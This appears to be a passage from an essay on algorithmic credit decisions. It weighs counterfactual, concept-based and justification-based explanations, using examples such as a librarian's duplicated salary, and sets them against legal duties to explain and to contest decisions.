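Mostowy favours two forms of explanation because of what a fair appeal requires. People contest a decision to get it changed, so they need to know what would change it, which a counterfactual can show. They also need to test the evidence against them, as defendants do by questioning witnesses. Applicants can't question a network, but they could use a tool that shows how the score changes when they try different values for their data. FICO's public score estimator works roughly like this, although it returns only a range based on the user's answers. Mostowy would prefer a tool that uses the applicant's real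 data and the real model.

The argument for experiments is stronger than the one for counterfactuals, because knowing what would change a decision often doesn't show that the decision was wrong. "You would have got the loan if you had earned 5,000 more" helps with the next application but gives no grounds for complaint. Huang and Grote note that counterfactuals useful for contesting a decision tend to involve things people cannot easily change, such as race. In their example, a rejected job applicant would have been hired if he had had one more year of experience, but also if he had been white. An employer that can choose between these explanations is unlikely to give the one about race.

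Discrimination can also be limited to people who share several characteristics. Ruling this out for ten yes-or-no characteristics would require testing 1,023 combinations. Experiments do not remove this burden, but they let the applicant choose which combinations to test first.

### Concepts by Mostowy's test

Mostowy complains that explanations often stop at neuron weights or sets of pixels, without summarising them in terms people use. Mostowy does not discuss concept-based methods, but concepts provide such terms. They also fit some of the psychological findings Mostowy cites, that people explain events by naming one or two causes and care more about causes than probabilities. "Irregular income" is a single cause in familiar words, whereas a TCAV score of 0.85 is only a proportion.

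People also want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect a conversation. A concept alone provides neither this contrast nor a conversation. The lender can add the contrast by comparing the photographer with an applicant it barely approved, but a conversation is harder to provide.

Suppose the lender uses the concept bottleneck model and gives her a web page with a slider for each concept. Moving "irregular income" from 0.90 to 0.30 lowers her predicted probability of default from 0.27 to 0.13. This shows her how much the concept matters, but she can't use the slider to test whether the 0.90 is right, and that score is itself evidence against her. To test it, she would need to change the transactions entered into the model.

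### A salary entered twice

Mostowy describes a highly rated Uber driver whom the company dismissed after its software flagged his account. The only reason Uber gave him was "fraudulent activities". The phrase is easy to understand, but he could only deny the accusation because he didn't know what he had supposedly done. A court in Amsterdam later held that Uber owed him more information.

A refusal for "irregular income" can have the same defect. Suppose a librarian earns 2,400 a month, but her bank records her salary twice in four of 24 months while changing its software. The fictional lender's network gives her a 0.22 probability of default, so the lender refuses her. The error makes her look richer, so if she suspected a mistake, she would probably look for missing payments rather than extra ones. She can truthfully reply that her income never changes, but it appears to vary in the lender's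 records.

The lender has to trace the concept to her records so that she has something she can dispute. It can change groups of related transactions and run each altered file through the network. The classifier for irregular income gives a total, and income counts as irregular if the total is above 5.

| Change to the file | Classifier total | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 0.22 |
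| Salary reduced to 2,400 in one of the four high months | 5.2 | 0.21 |
| Salary reduced to 2,400 in all four high months | 3.1 | 0.14 |
| Transfers from her mother removed | 5.7 | 0.22 |

Levelling the librarian's salary lowered both the classifier total and the probability. The lender needs the first result to show that "irregular income" is the right name for the reason, and the second to show that the salary entries help explain the refusal. It can then write: "Irregular income: we counted salary payments of 4,800 in March, June, September and December, and 2,400 in every other month." The librarian would see the error at once and could send her payslips.

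Listing the effect of each record separately would help less. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on credit scoring, reports that in 2025 the Regional Court of Bayreuth ordered a German credit bureau to disclose how it had weighted each piece of data and what the score would have been without it. (The 2024 paper on concept activation vectors has the same short title.) Such a list would be useful for a scorecard but not for the librarian, because removing a genuine salary payment would have the same effect as removing its duplicate.

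Huang and Grote suggest a simpler way to find errors, which is to ask applicants to confirm that their records are correct. In their example, a bank refuses a mortgage because it has recorded the applicant's debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. A counterfactual exposes the error only if it mentions that ratio and the applicant notices that hers is already low enough. Asking applicants to check their records works well for a dozen facts, but few people will check 1,800 transactions line by line. A concept shows them which lines to check, so the lender should provide both the concept and the records, much as Illinois already requires insurers to provide the items behind their reasons.

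### When nobody can act on the counterfactual

The lender can also calculate what its network would have decided if a layer had represented the photographer's income as borderline instead of irregular. The counterfactual may be true, but it does not describe anything she could do.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue that counterfactuals and principal reasons both depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook, including that a change in a feature corresponds to a real action. The link between a concept and a particular action is even looser. The photographer could make her income more regular by taking a salaried job or by asking clients for monthly retainers, and each would change other parts of her file too.

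Another assumption is that the training data show which changes are comparable. Software might treat one fewer overdraft and one more year with the same bank as equally small steps because customers often differ by that much. The photographer could avoid an overdraft by transferring money in time, but the other step takes a year.

Such explanations also don't account for how a change would affect the rest of a person's life. The photographer might get the loan by giving up freelance work, but lose more than the loan is worth.

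Finally, they assume that the model stays the same, that it has only two possible outcomes and that increasing a favourable feature always helps the applicant. The old scoring rule for length of residence violates the last assumption, because an applicant could lose points by waiting a few months.

A lender could tailor its advice to each applicant, but it would need to know much more about their lives. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan use the term "autonomy paradox" for this tension between respecting people's autonomy and intruding on it. Huang and Grote would let applicants, who already know their own circumstances, choose which changes to test.

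### Why an explanation rarely shows that a decision was wrong

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what would prove a decision wrong by the lender's own standards. They distinguish two kinds of error: refusing someone who would have repaid, and refusing someone whose true risk, given accurate records, is below the lender's limit.

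They then examine three popular explanation methods and find that none can establish either error, even if the applicant's intuitions about lending are correct. Suppose a refused applicant scores 0.201, and an otherwise identical applicant with one fewer overdraft fee scores 0.199 and is approved. If such similar people deserve the same decision, the lender must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be approving the second applicant rather than refusing the first.

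The same problem affects LIME, a method that approximates a model near one applicant with a simple weighted sum. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, which seems absurd. At most, this shows that the model's estimate is wrong for a similar applicant. The third method, Anchors, looks for a few conditions that almost guarantee a decision. It can show that the model decides a similar case wrongly, but not the applicant's own. Since most models make errors somewhere, this is weak evidence for overturning a refusal.

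Freiesleben and colleagues did not analyse methods that examine a network's inner workings, though they expect the same result. They seem to be right about concept-based explanations, because even a perfectly faithful account of how the network arrived at 0.27 does not show whether the photographer would have defaulted. Discrimination is an exception, because evidence that the network used a protected trait can show that a decision was unlawful even if the prediction was accurate. The paper deliberately sets such ethical grounds aside.

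Freiesleben and colleagues propose other kinds of evidence, such as a corrected record. If the librarian proves that her salary was always 2,400 and the network approves the corrected file, the lender can maintain its refusal only by doubting its own model. To find such cases, applicants would need to see their data and test a limited number of alternatives.

Another kind is disagreement among equally good models. The lender could train 100 networks by the same procedure, varying choices such as the random starting weights. Suppose 65 refuse the photographer and 35 approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 35 of the networks are wrong about her, so a network picked at random has at least a 35 percent chance of being wrong. Agreement would not show that the decision is correct, because all 100 networks may have learned the same mistake.

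Applicants could also submit evidence that the model did not use. The photographer might have savings at another bank or a signed contract for monthly work. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that additional information cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the lender uses it optimally. But the network has no input for a signed contract, so a person would have to judge it.

Concept-based explanations are most useful for this last kind of evidence. A photographer who knows that the problem was irregular income will think of sending proof of her savings, which she might not do after reading a list of transactions.

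Huang and Grote also hold that information makes a decision contestable if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it would not be enough to overturn the decision. An accurate concept with the records behind it can often meet that standard.

### Górski's case for justification

Górski argues that technical explanations of credit decisions create a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply with transparency rules while their customers gain nothing. According to Górski, explanation methods serve the needs of developers, and their raw output does not give consumers the knowledge they need to understand the system and protect their interests.

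Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions, and draws on a distinction in the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. Mood or intuition may influence a judge, but a judgment contains facts, legal rules and an argument connecting them. A Polish court also cannot simply write that an expert witness settled the matter. In Górski's view, a bank that relies on a score should have to meet a similar standard.

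Such a justification to the photographer might read: "We may lend only if you are likely to meet the monthly repayment of 350. In five of the last 24 months no client paid you, and in three of those your balance was below 350. We therefore consider the risk too high." The concept supplies the central fact, and the rest of the letter connects it to a rule. She can dispute either the fact or the rule's application to her.

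The lender could write this letter without knowing what its network did. If the network reacted to airline tickets, the argument about repayments would be sensible but false. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, with logical rules to support them, but acknowledges that these models can invent facts. Neither American nor European law lets a lender substitute a persuasive argument for the real reason, so a justification can only supplement a faithful explanation.

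Even a faithful explanation can leave a rule looking arbitrary, as with the scoring rule for length of residence. "You often buy airline tickets" could be an accurate reason, traceable to 30 entries on a bank statement, but the photographer would still want to know why buying tickets should matter. Selbst and Barocas conclude that when people can't intuitively make sense of a rule, they need to know why the developers built the model as they did, and that companies should document those choices.

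### Was a duty to explain ever a duty to justify?

Górski's critics can reply that duties to explain a decision were never meant to prove that it was right. American law supports this reply, since it can require a lender to cite "age of automobile" as a reason without requiring the lender to say why that matters. Separate rules prohibit discrimination, and bank supervisors check whether models work. On this view, a letter that accurately reports an odd reason satisfies the duty to explain, and the applicant or a regulator can then ask whether the reason was lawful.

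Huang and Grote's distinctions support the same conclusion. They think it is unreasonable to expect ordinary applicants to evaluate a model's reliability, because that takes statistical expertise. In their view, experts should do the evaluation, and the public should receive assurance that they have done it.

The reply is convincing for the United States but less so for the European Union, where borrowers can ask for a review. The reviewer has to judge the refusal by some standard, so the lender will eventually need to justify it. But the lender could still explain the refusal in the first letter and justify it only if the photographer objects. The lender would then also know which point she disputes.

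If the lender only owes an explanation, the applicant has to find the error, whereas a duty to justify the decision requires the lender to show that its reasons are sound, including for people who would never have thought to complain.

### What people make of explanations

Górski also draws on experience with lawyers. In one study, Górski and a co-author showed lawyers texts in which software had marked the passages that mattered most for its classification. The lawyers were used to facts and chains of argument, and were unsure what to make of the marks. In a later study, tax lawyers found technical explanations completely unlike the material they normally worked with. Loan applicants with no legal training are unlikely to find such output easier to understand.

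Other research measures whether explanations increase trust. According to Mostowy, better explanations can make people more willing to accept unfavourable decisions. Lenders may welcome this, but willingness to accept a decision is a poor measure of understanding. The experiment with pixel maps showed that people can be just as confident when they misread an explanation.

A better test would measure whether people can find a mistake. The lender could give volunteers the librarian's bank statement, with the duplicated salary entries. One group would also receive the phrase "irregular income", another would receive the phrase and the relevant entries, and a third would receive only the statement. The lender would count how many people in each group found the duplicates and how many objected to correct entries.

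### Expert help

Applicants may also need someone to tell them what to look for. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. He knew his diagnosis but might not have realised that it had affected his test results. Huang and Grote propose letting people test several changes that they choose, with help from case workers who know the law, the statistics and earlier disputes. The company would have to limit the number of tests, because unlimited access could let outsiders reconstruct the model or infer other people's data.

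Bauer and colleagues propose an independent intermediary that would hold lenders' models and the necessary training data. It would send applicants reports on the decisions made about them and give supervisors reports on each model as a whole, without revealing trade secrets. Their main reason is that lenders can otherwise choose the explanation that suits them. They add that courts often lack the expertise to judge explanation methods, and that German civil courts, unlike Austrian authorities, cannot withhold trade secrets from the opposing party.

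Bauer and colleagues would base individual reports on Shapley values and counterfactuals. An intermediary with access to the whole model could test concepts too. It could keep one set of examples of "irregular income" for all lenders, so that no lender could choose examples that suited it. It could also trace the concept to each applicant's records. The intermediary would still need enough labelled examples from different kinds of customers.

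The intermediary could be a public agency, which would be more independent but perhaps slow, or a business that lenders pay, which would have a reason to please them. Data protection law complicates both options, because a lender that collected personal data to train a model is not automatically allowed to use the same data to explain it. Lenders would also remain responsible for their own explanations. If the intermediary's report contradicted a lender's letter, the applicant could use the discrepancy to claim damages.
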